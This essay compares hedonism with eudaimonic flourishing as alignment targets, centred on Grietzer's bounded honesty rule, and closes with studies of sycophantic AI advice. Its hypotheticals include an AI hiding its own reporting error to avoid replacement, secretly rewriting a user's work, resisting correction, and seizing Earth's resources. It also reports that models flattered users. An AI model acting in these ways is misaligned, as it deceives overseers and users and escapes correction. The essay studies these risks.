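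Grietzer gives no evidence about what most people want, though some exists elsewhere. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, proposes that AI systems should support human flourishing, and counts character and close relationships as parts of it. But there are exceptions besides hedonistic utilitarians. Someone who wants AI systems to satisfy as many preferences as possible, for example, need not care whether anyone reflects on those preferences. Grietzer's claim about rational activity is more convincing, at least for adult humans, because it is hard to imagine a good life of friendship or science in which nobody ever acts for a reason.

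If flourishing includes rational activity, that activity presumably has some aim. The obvious suggestion is that it aims at as much flourishing as possible. Grietzer thinks this leads to a dilemma about how agency contributes to flourishing:

- **Agency is valuable only as exercised.** On this view, a novelist's revisions are good because she chose them rationally, whatever happens to the book. Grietzer objects that this turns her work into a ritual. Novelists revise chapters to improve them, and gymnasts practise flips to get better at flips.
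- **Agency is merely a means.** On this view, an intimate conversation is good only because it leads to a closer friendship. But being close to someone consists largely of such conversations. Grietzer asks what the good of friendship could be if talking openly is not part of it, or the good of mathematics if doing mathematics is not.

In a note, he adds that there are two versions of the view that agency is valuable only when exercised. Either the actions are valuable however someone chooses them, or they are valuable only in combination with a rational choice. Both versions leave out the novelist's concern for her book.

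The value of the novelist's agency seems to depend on her work contributing to the book, so the work and the improved book are not two separate goods. Suppose an AI system secretly rewrites her manuscript better than she could, while letting her go on revising a draft it will discard. She exercises her judgement as fully as before, and the book improves even more. If the two goods were separate, this would be better than leaving her alone. Yet it seems worse, because her work no longer contributes anything to the book.

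So part of what matters is that the book is better *because of* her work. A consequentialist can accept this and value that connection for its own sake, just as someone can value how the moments of a life fit together, so the dilemma does not refute consequentialism. But it does show that a system could provide plenty of good results and careful thinking and still leave out what makes agency valuable. Grietzer's own solution is that people aim to take part well in a continuing activity, which he thinks calls for a different way of deliberating.

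### Why community resists summing

Friendship also depends on a connection, in this case between people. Every term in the hedonistic formula, vᵢ(t), belongs to one being at one time. Pleasure fits this formula because, as Aristotle says, it is complete at every moment, like seeing, and lasting longer would not make it more complete. Building a temple, by contrast, is complete only when the temple is finished, and fluting a column makes sense only as part of the whole. Friendship seems more like building the temple. Two people waiting together in silence at an airport may be old friends or strangers with nothing to say, and which they are depends on the years before.

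Suppose Ines and Tom write to each other for twenty years after Tom moves abroad. They confide in each other, fall out over politics and make up. Suppose instead that someone intercepts every letter from the start, and a program without feelings answers each of them in the other's style. Ines and Tom feel exactly the same as they would have if the letters had arrived, so their total pleasure is the same. But in the second case they had no friendship during those years, although both believed they did.

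The earlier comparison between a friendship and a series of warm baths concerned relations among one woman's experiences. Here, even a complete record of what Ines and Tom each experienced, in order, would not reveal whether they had been friends. To register the difference, one has to add something to the formula that isn't in either mind:

V′ = Σᵢ Σₜ vᵢ(t) + Σᵢ﹤ⱼ f(i, j)

where f(i, j) is the value of the relationship between two people. If a real friendship of this length is worth 500, the real correspondence scores 8,500 and the fake one 8,000.

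So a sum of value can include friendship, but not if it only adds up the states of individual minds at individual moments. Larger communities are harder to include because their value doesn't divide neatly into pairs. A hundred people form 4,950 pairs, and nobody can be close to ninety-nine others. The relationship between two members of an orchestra also depends on how the rest of the orchestra plays.

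Valuing friendship in this way does not require valuing groups above their members. Nussbaum holds that capabilities belong first to individuals and only derivatively to groups. A friendship can be good for both Ines and Tom without being located inside either of them. The hedonist will reply that neither loses anything if the letters never arrive, since they would never notice.

### Whether agency and company matter only because people enjoy them

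Hedonists can grant that people want to run their own lives and have real friends, and say that these things benefit them only through the pleasure they bring. Aristotle gives the best counterexample when he remarks that nobody would want to have a child's mind for life, even if it meant enjoying childish things as much as possible. This case has an advantage over the experience machine because nobody deceives the person, and he lives in the real world among real people. He lacks the ability to understand his situation and direct his life, so if we think he is badly off, that is probably why.

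Suppose parents learn of a safe treatment that would keep their daughter at the mental age of five for life. She would have somewhat more pleasure in total than if she grew up, and someone would always look after her. Few parents would choose the treatment for her sake, which seems to be strong evidence that they regard agency as good for her. A hedonist may suspect that adults are simply attached to being adults, but the daughter's familiar state is childhood. Someone who distrusts moral reactions in general, as Sinhababu does, would still not accept this evidence.

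The evidence that company is part of flourishing is weaker. Aristotle says that no one would choose to have the whole world if it meant being alone, but a life alone is usually miserable, which is enough to explain the refusal. A fair test would involve a hermit who is perfectly content and never misses anyone. Some people think his life is impoverished and others admire it. Aristotle also points out that we praise a friend, who aims at our good, and criticise a flatterer, who aims at our pleasure, but that may show only that we disapprove of the flatterer's motives.

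Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory holds that people have basic psychological needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness. Autonomy here means acting from choice and in line with one's own values, and relatedness means feeling close to others and cared for by them. In an early experiment, published in 1971, Deci paid some students for solving puzzles and then stopped. Afterwards they spent less of their free time on the puzzles than they had before he paid them, while unpaid students did not lose interest in the same way. Later researchers have found in many countries that people who report more autonomy and relatedness also tend to report more satisfaction with life and more pleasant feelings.

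These findings concern the causes of well-being. Researchers measure autonomy and relatedness separately from well-being, then look for a link. If they measure well-being by satisfaction and pleasant feelings, a hedonist can take the result as evidence that autonomy and relatedness are excellent means to pleasure. If they count autonomy as part of well-being, as some questionnaires do, then autonomous people score higher by definition. Neither approach can show whether autonomy would be good for someone who got no pleasure from it. The questionnaires also measure whether people *feel* connected, so Ines and Tom would give the same answers whether or not their letters arrived.

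The findings give a hedonist strong practical reasons to protect the choices and friendships of people alive today. They give her much less reason to include choice and friendship in a future of newly designed minds, because a system that could design minds could create ones that don't need either.

### Whether human nature shows what is good

Another objection, aimed at Aristotle's method, is that even if reasoning and social life are central to human nature, it doesn't follow that they are good. Nussbaum agrees. She imagines a child whose family and society have kept her natural capacity for cruelty from developing, and says that nobody would call this child deformed. Nor would anyone pity a child who never learned to whistle "Yankee Doodle Dandy" while standing on her head. That ability is harmless and probably has some basis in human nature, but it isn't important. Other animals may be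 incapable of cruelty or of whistling upside down, so both examples count against looking for the human good in whatever is peculiar to human beings.

Nussbaum thinks we can learn from human nature what people can do and what difficulties they face. To decide which capabilities matter, she asks what a life worthy of human dignity requires, and she expects people to argue about each case. If someone asks why play should be on her list of capabilities, she points to women who do a full day's paid work and then all the housework. She says this damages their health and friendships, and adds that play is partly what makes a human life worthwhile.

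This reply works, but Nussbaum admits that dignity is a vague idea and cannot serve as a self-evident foundation. If her choices depend on ethical judgement, they are open to Sinhababu's doubts about how reliable such judgement is. She therefore has no independent proof to offer a hedonist who weighs the cases differently.

The hedonist argument from nature is no stronger. Aristotle reports that Eudoxus, a contemporary of Plato, thought pleasure was the good because all creatures pursue it. Aristotle accepts that what everyone pursues is good in some way, but replies that this shows only that pleasure is one good among others. He also cites Plato's argument that a pleasant life is better with wisdom than without it, so pleasure alone can't be the good. A hedonist would deny that wisdom improves a life unless it adds pleasure, so the dispute again depends on judgements about cases like the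 child who never grows up.

### Animals, infants and people with severe cognitive disabilities

If the good is rational activity, it may seem that nothing can be good or bad for a mouse or a newborn baby. Hedonism explains much more simply why it is bad to hurt them, since their pain is bad in the same way as anyone else's.

Few defenders of flourishing hold such a narrow view. Aristotle gives each kind of animal its own function and its own pleasures, and quotes Heraclitus's remark that asses would prefer sweepings to gold. Nussbaum applies her approach to other species, and thinks a good description of how a species lives should guide us more for animals than for human beings. The activities she values, such as lying peacefully in the grass, need not involve deliberation. Infants are easier to include because they are developing the capacity to reason, and Nussbaum holds that others should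 help them develop it.

People with severe cognitive disabilities are a harder case. Nussbaum gives equal entitlements to everyone who has human parents and is capable of some kind of active striving. She excludes only people in a permanent vegetative state and those born without most of their brain. She notes that the court cases opening public schools to children with severe cognitive disabilities appealed to dignity. Many of these children could probably have been satisfied without education, so a case based on satisfaction alone might have failed. This example helps critics of hedonism because it suggests that others should help a child's mind develop even if she would be just as happy without that help.

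When someone cannot make choices at all, Nussbaum would have a surrogate exercise some capabilities for her, for example by voting on her behalf. This protects her interests and her equal standing as a citizen, but it is less convincing as an account of what makes her life go well, because the surrogate does the reasoning. A better answer is that several things make lives good, and that a life with little deliberation can be rich in affection, play and pleasure. This answer treats rational agency as one part of flourishing among several, which is a weaker conclusion than that of the function argument. It also means that Grietzer's claim about rational activity cannot hold for everyone who flourishes.

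Judging a being's good by its species also gives no guidance about minds that a developer invents. If a being's good is whatever suits its kind, a mind designed to repeat one pleasant moment would flourish by repeating it. Anyone who objects to a universe of such minds has to say that some forms of life are better than others.

### Oppressive communities

Communities can also harm their members. In *Politics*, Aristotle defends slavery and the rule of men over women as natural. He thinks some people can follow reason but do not possess it, so they are better off with a master. He says that a natural slave and his master have a common interest and are friends. A hedonist can condemn slavery for the enormous suffering it causes, without any theory of community.

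Aristotle's claim that some people are slaves by nature is false, and he has trouble defending it. He admits, for instance, that free men and slaves often lack the bodies he thinks suit them. Without that claim, his view that the human good lies in using reason is a strong argument against slavery, since a slave has to act on someone else's decisions.

MacIntyre's theory offers less protection. He argues that a practice needs justice, courage and honesty among those who take part, but this doesn't obviously help people the participants never let in. The members of a chess club could exclude women and still play superb chess. They might miss some good players, but that loss to chess isn't the main thing wrong with excluding women.

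Nussbaum deals with the problem more directly, by treating each person as an end. She criticises governments that support the family as a unit without asking how each member fares. She also mentions poor residents of Gujarat, in India, who take pride in their state's development although they gain little from it. On her account, affiliation includes being treated as an equal, so a community that humiliates some members fails them, however close the others are. She would prohibit slavery even if the majority favoured it and the slaves had agreed to it by contract.

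The hedonist's objection to slavery is less secure than Nussbaum's, because it depends on how slaves feel. If an AI system made people content to be slaves, and this raised total pleasure, the hedonist would have to approve. Nussbaum would still object, because those people could not plan their own lives. For the same reason, she can criticise a community that gives its members security and affection but does not let them question its rules.

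## Flourishing as a way of acting rather than a quantity

Someone who accepts that agency and community are parts of a good life can still ask an AI system to produce as much flourishing as possible. The online essay *Eudaimonic Utilitarianism* takes this approach, treating eudaimonia as the state a rational agent reaches when it achieves its goals. The essay accepts that the agent need not be human or even sentient, so a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI system whose only goal is to make paperclips, might count as flourishing when it succeeds. *Towards Artificial Virtuous Agents* (2022) also connects eudaimonia with maximising, comparing the pursuit of it to the way a reinforcement learner improves its actions to gain more reward.

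A better definition of flourishing would exclude the paperclip maximiser, but Grietzer argues in a February 2026 essay for The Gradient that flourishing is a poor thing to maximise under any definition. He thinks it consists partly of a way of deliberating, which he calls eudaimonic rationality. He contrasts this with the reasoning of a consequentialist agent, which judges outcomes separately from the actions that lead to them. Such an agent values two complete histories of the world almost equally if they differ only in whether it performed a certain action. The novelist whose manuscript an AI system secretly rewrote would care about that kind of difference, even if both histories contained the same finished book. Whitton's dissertation defends the related view that practical reasoning ultimately aims at virtuous activity rather than a state of affairs.

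### What a mathematician tries to do

Grietzer's main example is the mathematician Terence Tao's account of good mathematics. Mathematicians value elegant proofs, strong theorems and clear explanations, but Tao thinks the best work also belongs to a larger story, building on earlier discoveries and leading to later ones. Mathematicians often sense that a result is "on to something" before they can say what. Tao also observes that mathematics that is good in one way tends to lead to mathematics that is good in other ways, and he conjectures that a single notion of quality underlies them all.

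A consequentialist can divide this account into a measure of value, such as the number of elegant proofs and strong theorems, and a theory about which work leads to more of them. A mathematician's sense that a problem is promising would then be a useful tool for raising that number. Grietzer finds this division artificial. He thinks part of what makes mathematics good is its tendency to lead to more good mathematics, just as part of being a healthy tiger is having a body that will keep the tiger healthy for the next five minutes. This can't be the whole definition of a healthy tiger, since a healthy human's body also keeps the human healthy.

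He summarises what the mathematician does as "promote *x* *x*-ingly". She cares about results, including the future of her field, but she tries to influence that future by doing good mathematics. Similarly, friends deepen a friendship by being good friends, and citizens can promote democracy democratically.

When several apparent goods sustain one another, Grietzer takes it as evidence that people are right to value them and the whole they belong to. Consequentialists tend to make the opposite inference. If freedom reliably makes people healthier, richer and longer-lived, they infer that it is valuable only as a means, because it would be a strange coincidence if something good in itself were also so useful. The hedonist who compared valuing friendship with a miser's love of money reasoned similarly. Grietzer points out that people defend research in quantum physics by citing the technology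 it made possible, without meaning that the technology is all that makes the research worthwhile.

This describes well how people argue, but it is weak evidence about what is valuable. A feud between two families also sustains itself, because each killing gives the other side a reason for the next, and the loyalty and courage it demands reinforce each other. Grietzer says his conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and he admits that bad work can spread too. He does show that a thing's usefulness is no evidence against its being good in itself.

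### When good work leads to more good work

A mathematician might try to do excellent mathematics, or to maximise the total amount of excellent mathematics that anyone will ever do. Grietzer thinks that Tao's account fits both aims, because in ordinary circumstances they lead to roughly the same choice among mathematical actions. Robbing a bank to fund a research institute is not among those choices, because it isn't a mathematical action, even though it might lead to more mathematics than any proof would.

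Even within mathematics, the two aims can conflict. In one of Grietzer's notes, a billionaire promises 100 billion dollars to mathematical research if Jacob Lurie, a distinguished mathematician, does some long division by hand. The long division would do more for mathematics than anything else he could work on, but it would not be excellent mathematics.

Grietzer argues that an activity can guide people in this way only if the two aims usually agree, and calls this requirement the material efficacy condition. Acting well must reliably lead to more acting well, for example by building skill and knowledge. Of the actions within the activity, the best must also be roughly the most effective at promoting its future. The quality in question must also go along with more specific qualities that people already value, as excellence in mathematics goes along with clear explanations.

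Not every quality meets this condition. If generosity meant giving away everything one has, a woman who gave away all her savings would have nothing left to give next year, and her generosity would soon end unless she inspired others. A more moderate generosity, which left her able to earn and give again, might meet the condition.

*Some Thoughts on Virtue Ethics for AIs*, an earlier statement of these ideas, was online by May 2023, and one reader dismissed them as meaningless or tautological. Grietzer replied that a quality is "self-promoting" if acting with more of it reliably increases the total amount of it one can expect in one's future actions. Saying that a quality is self-promoting is not a tautology, because it is a causal claim that can be false, as it is for reckless generosity. But testing such a claim requires a way to rate actions that does not already depend on their effects.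 This is hard in mathematics, because Grietzer counts leading to further good work as part of excellence.

The condition does not rule out pleasure, either. A machine that felt bliss while building more machines like itself would promote pleasure pleasantly, and each new machine would do the same. Grietzer could say that these machines lack the other qualities people value, but a hedonist thinks only pleasure is worth valuing. His account of practices therefore can't settle the dispute between pleasure and flourishing. It mainly describes how people who already value flourishing can pursue it.

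### Scientists who would cheat for the truth

Grietzer says there is a "type mismatch" between human flourishing and a consequentialist agent. In a part of his argument about cooperation, he compares two worlds. In the first, scientists promote what they think is true mainly by submitting research. In the second, they also use fraud, bribery and threats. Citing the philosopher Liam Kofi Bright's *On Fraud*, he says scientists who cared only about maximising truth would predictably end up in the second world.

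Suppose a scientist is 90 per cent sure that a drug works, but her trial was inconclusive. If she invents data showing that it does, her colleagues will probably come to believe something true. But if a hundred scientists do this for a hundred different claims, and each is right to be 90 per cent sure, about ninety truths and ten falsehoods will gain acceptance, and readers of the journals will no longer be able to tell which are which. Without the fraud, later trials might have exposed the ten falsehoods.

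Grietzer concludes that good work acts as a filter. Any scientist may be wrong about where her field should go, but if everyone has to influence it through research, the field can select the better contributions even if no individual's plan is right. The same filter would limit the damage from a very capable AI system with a mistaken view of science, provided that it tried to change science only by publishing research.

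A thoughtful truth-maximiser could foresee the harm a hundred frauds would do and decide to be honest. But a single fraud does little harm to general trust, so each scientist can still tell herself that hers will do more good than harm. Copies of one AI system would have less excuse for thinking this way, because they would probably all reason alike, and each could work out that many others would make the same decision.

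Grietzer admits that the filter may not deter an agent powerful enough to simulate the whole future of a civilisation, because such an agent would not need other people's research to correct its mistakes. The hedonist's reasons for following ordinary moral rules had the same weakness.

### Copies of Greek philosophy

Grietzer's other argument for a type mismatch does not depend on anyone's ignorance. Suppose an AI planner values philosophy and rates the work of Aristotle, or of the Indian philosopher Dharmakirti, as philosophy's greatest achievement. Should the planner fill the universe with separate civilisations that each reproduce classical Greek or Indian philosophy? If not, it needs a reason. It might give disproportionate weight to longer traditions, discount traditions that repeat each other, or decide that early philosophy was great mostly because of what it led to. Grietzer thinks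 any answer would be arbitrary.

Some invented figures show the difficulty. Suppose one run of Greek philosophy is worth 100, and each further copy is worth a fraction r of the one before. The total value of all the runs then stays below 100/(1 − r), however many the planner makes. The planner could instead create a single long, original tradition worth 2,000.

| Value of each copy relative to the last (r) | Limit on the total value of the copies | What the planner should choose |
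|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200 | The original tradition |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | The original tradition |
| 0.99 | 10,000 | Copies of Greek philosophy |

Philosophy gives the planner no basis for choosing between 0.9 and 0.99 as the value of r. A working philosopher never has to choose. At most, she compares the different ways her work might affect her tradition. Grietzer thinks the idea of a total amount of philosophical excellence makes sense only in comparisons like hers, and quickly loses its meaning when used to rank whole universes.

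This is a strong argument against assuming that flourishing has a total that a system could look up. It is less convincing as an argument that the planner's questions have no good answers, since a question can be hard without being meaningless. Some versions of these questions are also unavoidable. For example, a government choosing between funding ten similar philosophy departments and one unusual department has to decide how much repetition is worth. Grietzer could reply that the government needs only a local comparison, much like the philosopher's. That seems right for university departments, but it would not help anyone who had to choose between worlds.

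### Where a practice ends

An AI system that wanted to promote mathematics only by doing mathematics would have no reason to threaten anyone. But mathematicians do many things besides proving theorems. Grietzer asks whether a mathematician is doing mathematics when she picks up a pen, takes the bus to her office or buys amphetamines. He then asks the same about an AI mathematician when it starts a program, searches for new papers or "harvests Earth for compute".

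He thinks these questions are complex but not nonsensical, because a practice may have a natural boundary between its own workings and help from outside. He does not say exactly where the boundary of mathematics lies, though safety depends heavily on it. If acquiring computers counts as mathematics, a system could take over a country's power stations and still be promoting mathematics mathematically.

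Grietzer proposes assigning such work to support practices, which serve another activity but have standards of their own. A good couples' therapist is closely involved in a marriage without being part of it, and has to respect the couple's right to run their own relationship. Coaches, fundraisers and people who build offices for mathematicians have similar roles. Since people want AI systems mainly to help them, Grietzer thinks a theory of alignment should mostly be a theory of how to support other people's practices well.

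But the standards of therapy concern only the couple being treated. Grietzer imagines an AI therapist that treats a couple on Mars with great tact while it strips the Earth for computing power to become a better therapist. A system that supported the flourishing of humanity as a whole would have no outsiders to harm, but Grietzer doubts that this would work, because people don't directly grasp flourishing in general as something they do. They understand it as mathematics, friendship, art and other activities going well together.

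So Grietzer turns to virtues such as kindness and honesty, which apply to every activity. The therapist should do its work kindly, which includes being kind to people on Earth. This would solve the problem, but the Earth's protection would then come from kindness rather than from the idea of a support practice. It also raises the question of what to do when virtues conflict, such as when an honest remark would hurt one of the couple. He leaves the unity of the virtues "for another day".

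### A rule for being honest

Grietzer regards virtues as practices for two reasons. First, someone devoted to kindness wants more kindness in the future but tries to bring it about by kind means. Second, kind means often work, since people who are treated kindly may become kinder themselves. Kindness differs from mathematics mainly in having no subject matter of its own to limit what an agent does, so those limits have to come more from how the agent decides.

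Grietzer therefore gives a rule for deciding. Let x(a) be a rating of how honest an action a is, and let X be the total honesty of everything the agent does afterwards. The agent chooses the action with the highest value of

U(a) = f(x(a)) + g(E[X | a])

where E[X | a] is the total future honesty that the agent expects if it does a. Both f and g have upper limits, and the limit on g is lower. The agent therefore cares about future honesty, but cares more about being honest now.

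Suppose f can be at most 10 and g can be between 0 and 3. An AI system at a hospital discovers that it put a wrong figure in last month's report. If the managers find out, they may replace it with a less honest system. The invented scores for three possible actions are:

| Action | Honesty now | Value of future honesty | Total | Expected future honesty, without a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report the mistake at once, in full | 9 | 1 | 10 | 50 |
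| Report it with fewer details, and start a public log of all its later mistakes | 8.5 | 2.5 | 11 | 300 |
| Hide the mistake, keep the job and be honest for many years | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5,000 |

The system reports the mistake and starts the log, giving up a little frankness now for a better chance of being honest later. An agent that maximised total future honesty would hide the mistake, because it would compare only the figures in the last column.

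Because g is limited, future honesty can never add more than 3 points to any action's score. The agent therefore never chooses an action that, before counting the future, scores more than 3 points below the most honest one available. In the example, the most honest action scores 9 even without the future, while the lie can't score more than 4 in total, whether it would lead to 5,000 units of future honesty or 5 billion.

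This guarantee matters most for traits that are supposed to make AI systems safe. Developers want a system to be corrigible, which means letting people correct it. But if the system tried to maximise its corrigible behaviour over its whole existence, it would have a reason to stop people from making it less corrigible, by force if necessary. Grietzer imagines a system that finds it hard to be both transparent and nice to humans, so it replaces the humans with creatures who make it easier. Many researchers also suspect that an advanced system would find ways around simple prohibitions such as "never lie". An agent using Grietzer's rule would be honest because it valued honesty, so it would have less reason to look for loopholes.

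The rule still permits some lies, however. Suppose the hospital system's only alternative to a lie is an evasive answer that scores 3 for honesty now and 0.5 for the future. The lie still scores 4 in total, so the system lies. Grietzer thinks that, with real virtues, an agent almost always has some option that is both very virtuous and good for the future. This is plausible among people of reasonable goodwill, but less so when the agent deals with someone who punishes honesty.

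The basic rule also leaves out other agents' honesty. Grietzer suggests that a fuller version might add a third term for their future honesty. If that term could add up to 2 points, the agent might give up as much as 5 points of present honesty for the sake of the future. Each additional term of this kind weakens the guarantee unless designers lower the other limits.

### Whether training could produce such an agent

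Grietzer thinks that agents of this kind would be unusually stable. Training reinforces whatever succeeds, and competition spreads it. When a system succeeds in promoting honesty, its success reinforces the method it used, whether that was honesty or lying. He compares promoting honesty by lying to a government that sets up a secret police force to find and kill enemies of democracy, and raises its budget whenever it convincingly reports finding one. The police might eventually become a danger to democracy themselves. Similarly, an AI system that pursued a goal by any available means might develop internal processes that first served the goal and later replaced it. To avoid this, Grietzer proposes that every part of the system should work by the same standard.

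The comparison is a good warning against using bad means, but it doesn't show that good means are more successful. If a dishonest salesman takes customers from an honest one, his success reinforces dishonesty. The result therefore depends on whether honesty succeeds under the conditions in which developers train and use the system.

In an appendix, Grietzer proposes some conditions for training systems by reinforcement. Another model, probably a language model, would rate each action for a quality such as honesty or niceness, and the total reward would have an upper limit. He thinks this could work if:

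- what the system learns from highly rated actions carries over to new situations
- acting well usually brings enough skill and opportunity to make up for passing over more general kinds of power
- the system can keep becoming more capable without becoming less virtuous
- the trained system can serve as the basis for a better rating model, in the judgement of human experts, and developers can repeat the process.

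He illustrates the condition about skill and opportunity with two routes to becoming a great actor: becoming president of the United States and then attracting the best directors, or starting in a regional theatre, acting well and gradually getting invitations to work with better directors. The presidency brings more power, but the regional theatre is a workable route because good acting leads to chances to act better. He illustrates the condition about capability with an engineering manager. A nice manager can keep improving by learning more of the many techniques that are both nice and effective, even if the most effective managers are ruthless.

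Even on this reply, niceness may make a system less effective. If companies select the most effective systems, nice systems have to keep up with ruthless ones as well as improve. A commenter on *Aligning to Virtues*, an early 2026 essay that independently proposes virtues as an alignment target, makes a similar point about AI systems in conflict. He would rather have a system that shares his values and will do what it takes to win than one that plays fair and loses. Grietzer claims only that virtuous agents would be competitive in ordinary circumstances, and a contest between very powerful AI systems might not be ordinary.

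It is also unclear whether rewarding honest actions would produce an agent that uses Grietzer's rule, or instead one that tries to maximise honesty or get high ratings. *Some Thoughts on Virtue Ethics for AIs* leaves this open, and suggests that humans may acquire such values through some special feature of their minds or surroundings. Another commenter on *Aligning to Virtues* thinks that reinforcement learning almost inherently erodes virtue, because it wears down any inclination to resist temptation. Grietzer would expect the opposite if his conditions hold, so experiments could help settle the disagreement.

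### Whether a consequentialist could adopt the same rule

A consequentialist can accept nearly all of this as practical advice. Grietzer's rule could be a very good decision procedure for a utilitarian. If cheating tends to corrupt science and secret police tend to corrupt democracies, someone who cares only about outcomes has strong reasons to avoid both.

The two views differ when an agent is sure that breaking the rule would have better results. Suppose an agent knows that one lie will lead to far more honesty than the truth would. A consequentialist who had adopted the rule would think it had failed here, and would want an exception if she could make one safely. Grietzer thinks we should be glad that the agent refuses to lie. We understand fairly well what it means to be kind or honest here and now, but if an agent maximised kindness over the far future, the result would probably not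 be the kindness we had in mind.

That is still partly an argument about results, which isn't a problem for Grietzer. Developers can choose a system for the consequences they expect, even if the system doesn't choose its own actions that way. A cautious hedonist might therefore build the same system as Grietzer, at least for now, though unlike him she would regret that it never made hedonium.

Grietzer also grants that eudaimonic agents can be described as maximising expected utility, since almost any pattern of choices fits some utility function, and under his own rule the agent maximises U(a). So when he claims that rational people don't have goals, he means that the function describing their choices does not measure how good the world is apart from how they act. One can maximise flourishing in this limited sense, but U(a) is not an amount of flourishing in the world that a system could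 increase by whatever means it chose.

### How much the results matter

The rule counts only honesty, and people want more from AI systems than good character. In the discussion of *Aligning to Virtues*, one commenter asks who should run the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates air safety in the United States. He says it matters whether planes crash, not whether the person in charge is admirable. Someone replies that a powerful AI system whose only aim was to prevent crashes would destroy every plane and everyone able to build one. Neither example is fair to the best version of the view it attacks. Being careful includes thinking about crashes, so a regulator who neglected them would not be virtuous.

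Grietzer can take results into account by applying his rule to a virtue such as care and rating actions partly by their expected benefit to other people. But the ratings have an upper limit. Suppose preventing a crash that would kill ten people scores 9 for care, and preventing one that would kill 300 scores 9.8. If saving the ten would improve the system's own future carefulness enough to outweigh the 0.8 difference, the system might save them and let the 300 die. A utilitarian will say that the 290 additional lives matter more than the gain in carefulness. Designers could use a scale that separates these two cases better, but with any upper limit, preventing a large enough disaster will score almost the same as preventing a much larger one. With no limit, the system could justify almost anything by the number of people it would save, which is what Grietzer wanted to prevent. This is probably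 the most serious problem with his rule.

*Aligning to Virtues* makes a stronger case for virtues where rules are too rigid. A person who avoids lying may still mislead people, while an honest person tries to make sure they understand her. The essay also claims that people agree more about virtues than about outcomes. Commenters reply that much of this agreement is only about words. Nearly everyone admires duty and honour, but people disagree about whom they owe a duty to, and some have killed for honour. Developers who wanted a system to value "honour" would have to specify which kind. The essay concedes that this vagueness also makes it harder for them to check whether training has worked.

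### Gradual change towards hedonium

In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes discusses giving an AI system two kinds of motive modelled on human ones. One is a desire for people, and perhaps animals, to feel more pleasure and less displeasure. He thinks this desire alone might lead the system to strap everyone to tables on heroin drips, or to kill everyone and fill the universe with hedonium. The other kind is closer to virtue, and includes pride, respect for people's preferences and a wish to follow social norms.

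Byrnes fears that the system's desire for pleasure would eventually override its virtuous motives. The system might follow society's norms at every step while slowly shifting them towards hedonium, without intending to undermine them and sincerely believing that it was giving people good advice. He thinks the virtuous motives are "squishy" by comparison, partly because no clear line separates counselling people from manipulating them. But he says the combination might turn out to be fine.

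He is not replying to Grietzer, whose rule contains no unlimited desire for pleasure or anything else. But many developers will want their systems to care about results such as curing diseases, and an unlimited desire for these results could put the same steady pressure on a system's virtues.

Grietzer's theory may even make gradual change harder to notice, because he thinks practices should revise their own standards as they develop. Suppose that every year people come to accept behaviour that scores 0.1 points lower by the previous year's standard of honesty. After fifty years, an action that seems perfectly honest would score 5 points lower by the original standard than by the current one, although nobody accepted a large change. Having human experts judge each new rating model would help only if the experts' own standards had not also moved.

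### Whether human practices suit machines

Grietzer expects eudaimonic rationality to be natural for AI systems as well as for people, meaning roughly that it is stable, easy to learn and likely to arise in different kinds of minds. But humans developed mathematics and friendship while having human bodies, short lives and a need for one another. Quite different activities might be self-sustaining for a system that can copy itself and never dies. If machines are best at optimising, telling them to act excellently by their own standards would just mean telling them to optimise well.

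A better reason for optimism is that language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, including proofs, apologies and arguments about what counts as fair. They may acquire human standards this way without having to develop them. But a model can know what kindness requires without basing its decisions on that, and it also learns from human writing how people deceive each other.

The essay supports its claims about AI systems with arguments and analogies, and reports no experiments. Grietzer's funding proposal on Manifund, *virtue ethical rationality and training dynamics*, describes a plan to spend three to four months working out the claims, beginning to support them with evidence and turning them into guidelines for training language models. Researchers could usefully offer a trained system the chance to lie now in return for much more honesty later, in a situation unlike any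 in its training. Under Grietzer's rule, the system should refuse however large the gain, as long as it has a reasonably honest alternative. Since a system that had only learned to please its raters might also refuse, the researchers would need to test what it did when it believed nobody was checking.

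## Training and measuring AI systems for flourishing

Developers already train language models partly to please raters. People compare two answers to the same request, and developers fit a second model, called a preference model, to their choices. It gives every answer a score, r, such that the probability of a person choosing answer A over answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. If 60 per cent of people prefer a flattering answer to a candid one, the flattering answer scores about 0.4 higher. A system that always gave the highest-scoring answer would then flatter everyone, including the 40 per cent who wanted candour. In practice, developers limit how far this training can change a model and combine it with other methods, such as training on written principles. But ratings still matter, and two large studies suggest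 that people often don't give high ratings to answers that support their agency and relationships.

### Advice about quarrels

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied what happens when people ask an AI system about a conflict with someone else. They first tested 11 language models, which endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than human advisers did. In 2,000 of the test cases, users of a Reddit forum had judged that the person describing a dispute was in the wrong, but the models took that person's side 51 per cent of the time. One person had hung rubbish on a tree because a park had no bins. The most popular human reply was that visitors should take their rubbish home. According to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*, OpenAI's GPT-4o called the person's intention to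 clean up commendable.

Two experiments then measured the effect of such answers. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum and read an AI answer saying either that they were in the right or that they were in the wrong. In the second, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers had told the model to treat the person's behaviour either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Afterwards people rated themselves and the AI, mostly on scales from 1 to 7. Compared with those who got the critical version, people who got the flattering one gave these ratings:

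| | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| How right they thought they were | 2.04 points higher (62%) | 1.04 points higher (25%) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 1.45 points lower (28%) | 0.49 points lower (10%) |
| Quality of the AI's answers | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Trust in the AI's moral character | 6% higher | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using it again | 13% higher | 13% higher |

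The measure of willingness to repair combined three statements: that the person should apologise, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves. The flattering answers were also less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, which may partly explain the result.

*Science* published a peer-reviewed version of the paper under the same title in March 2026 (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), with a third experiment and 2,405 participants in total. The Decoder reports that neither making the answers more neutral in tone nor telling people the answers came from an AI made a difference.

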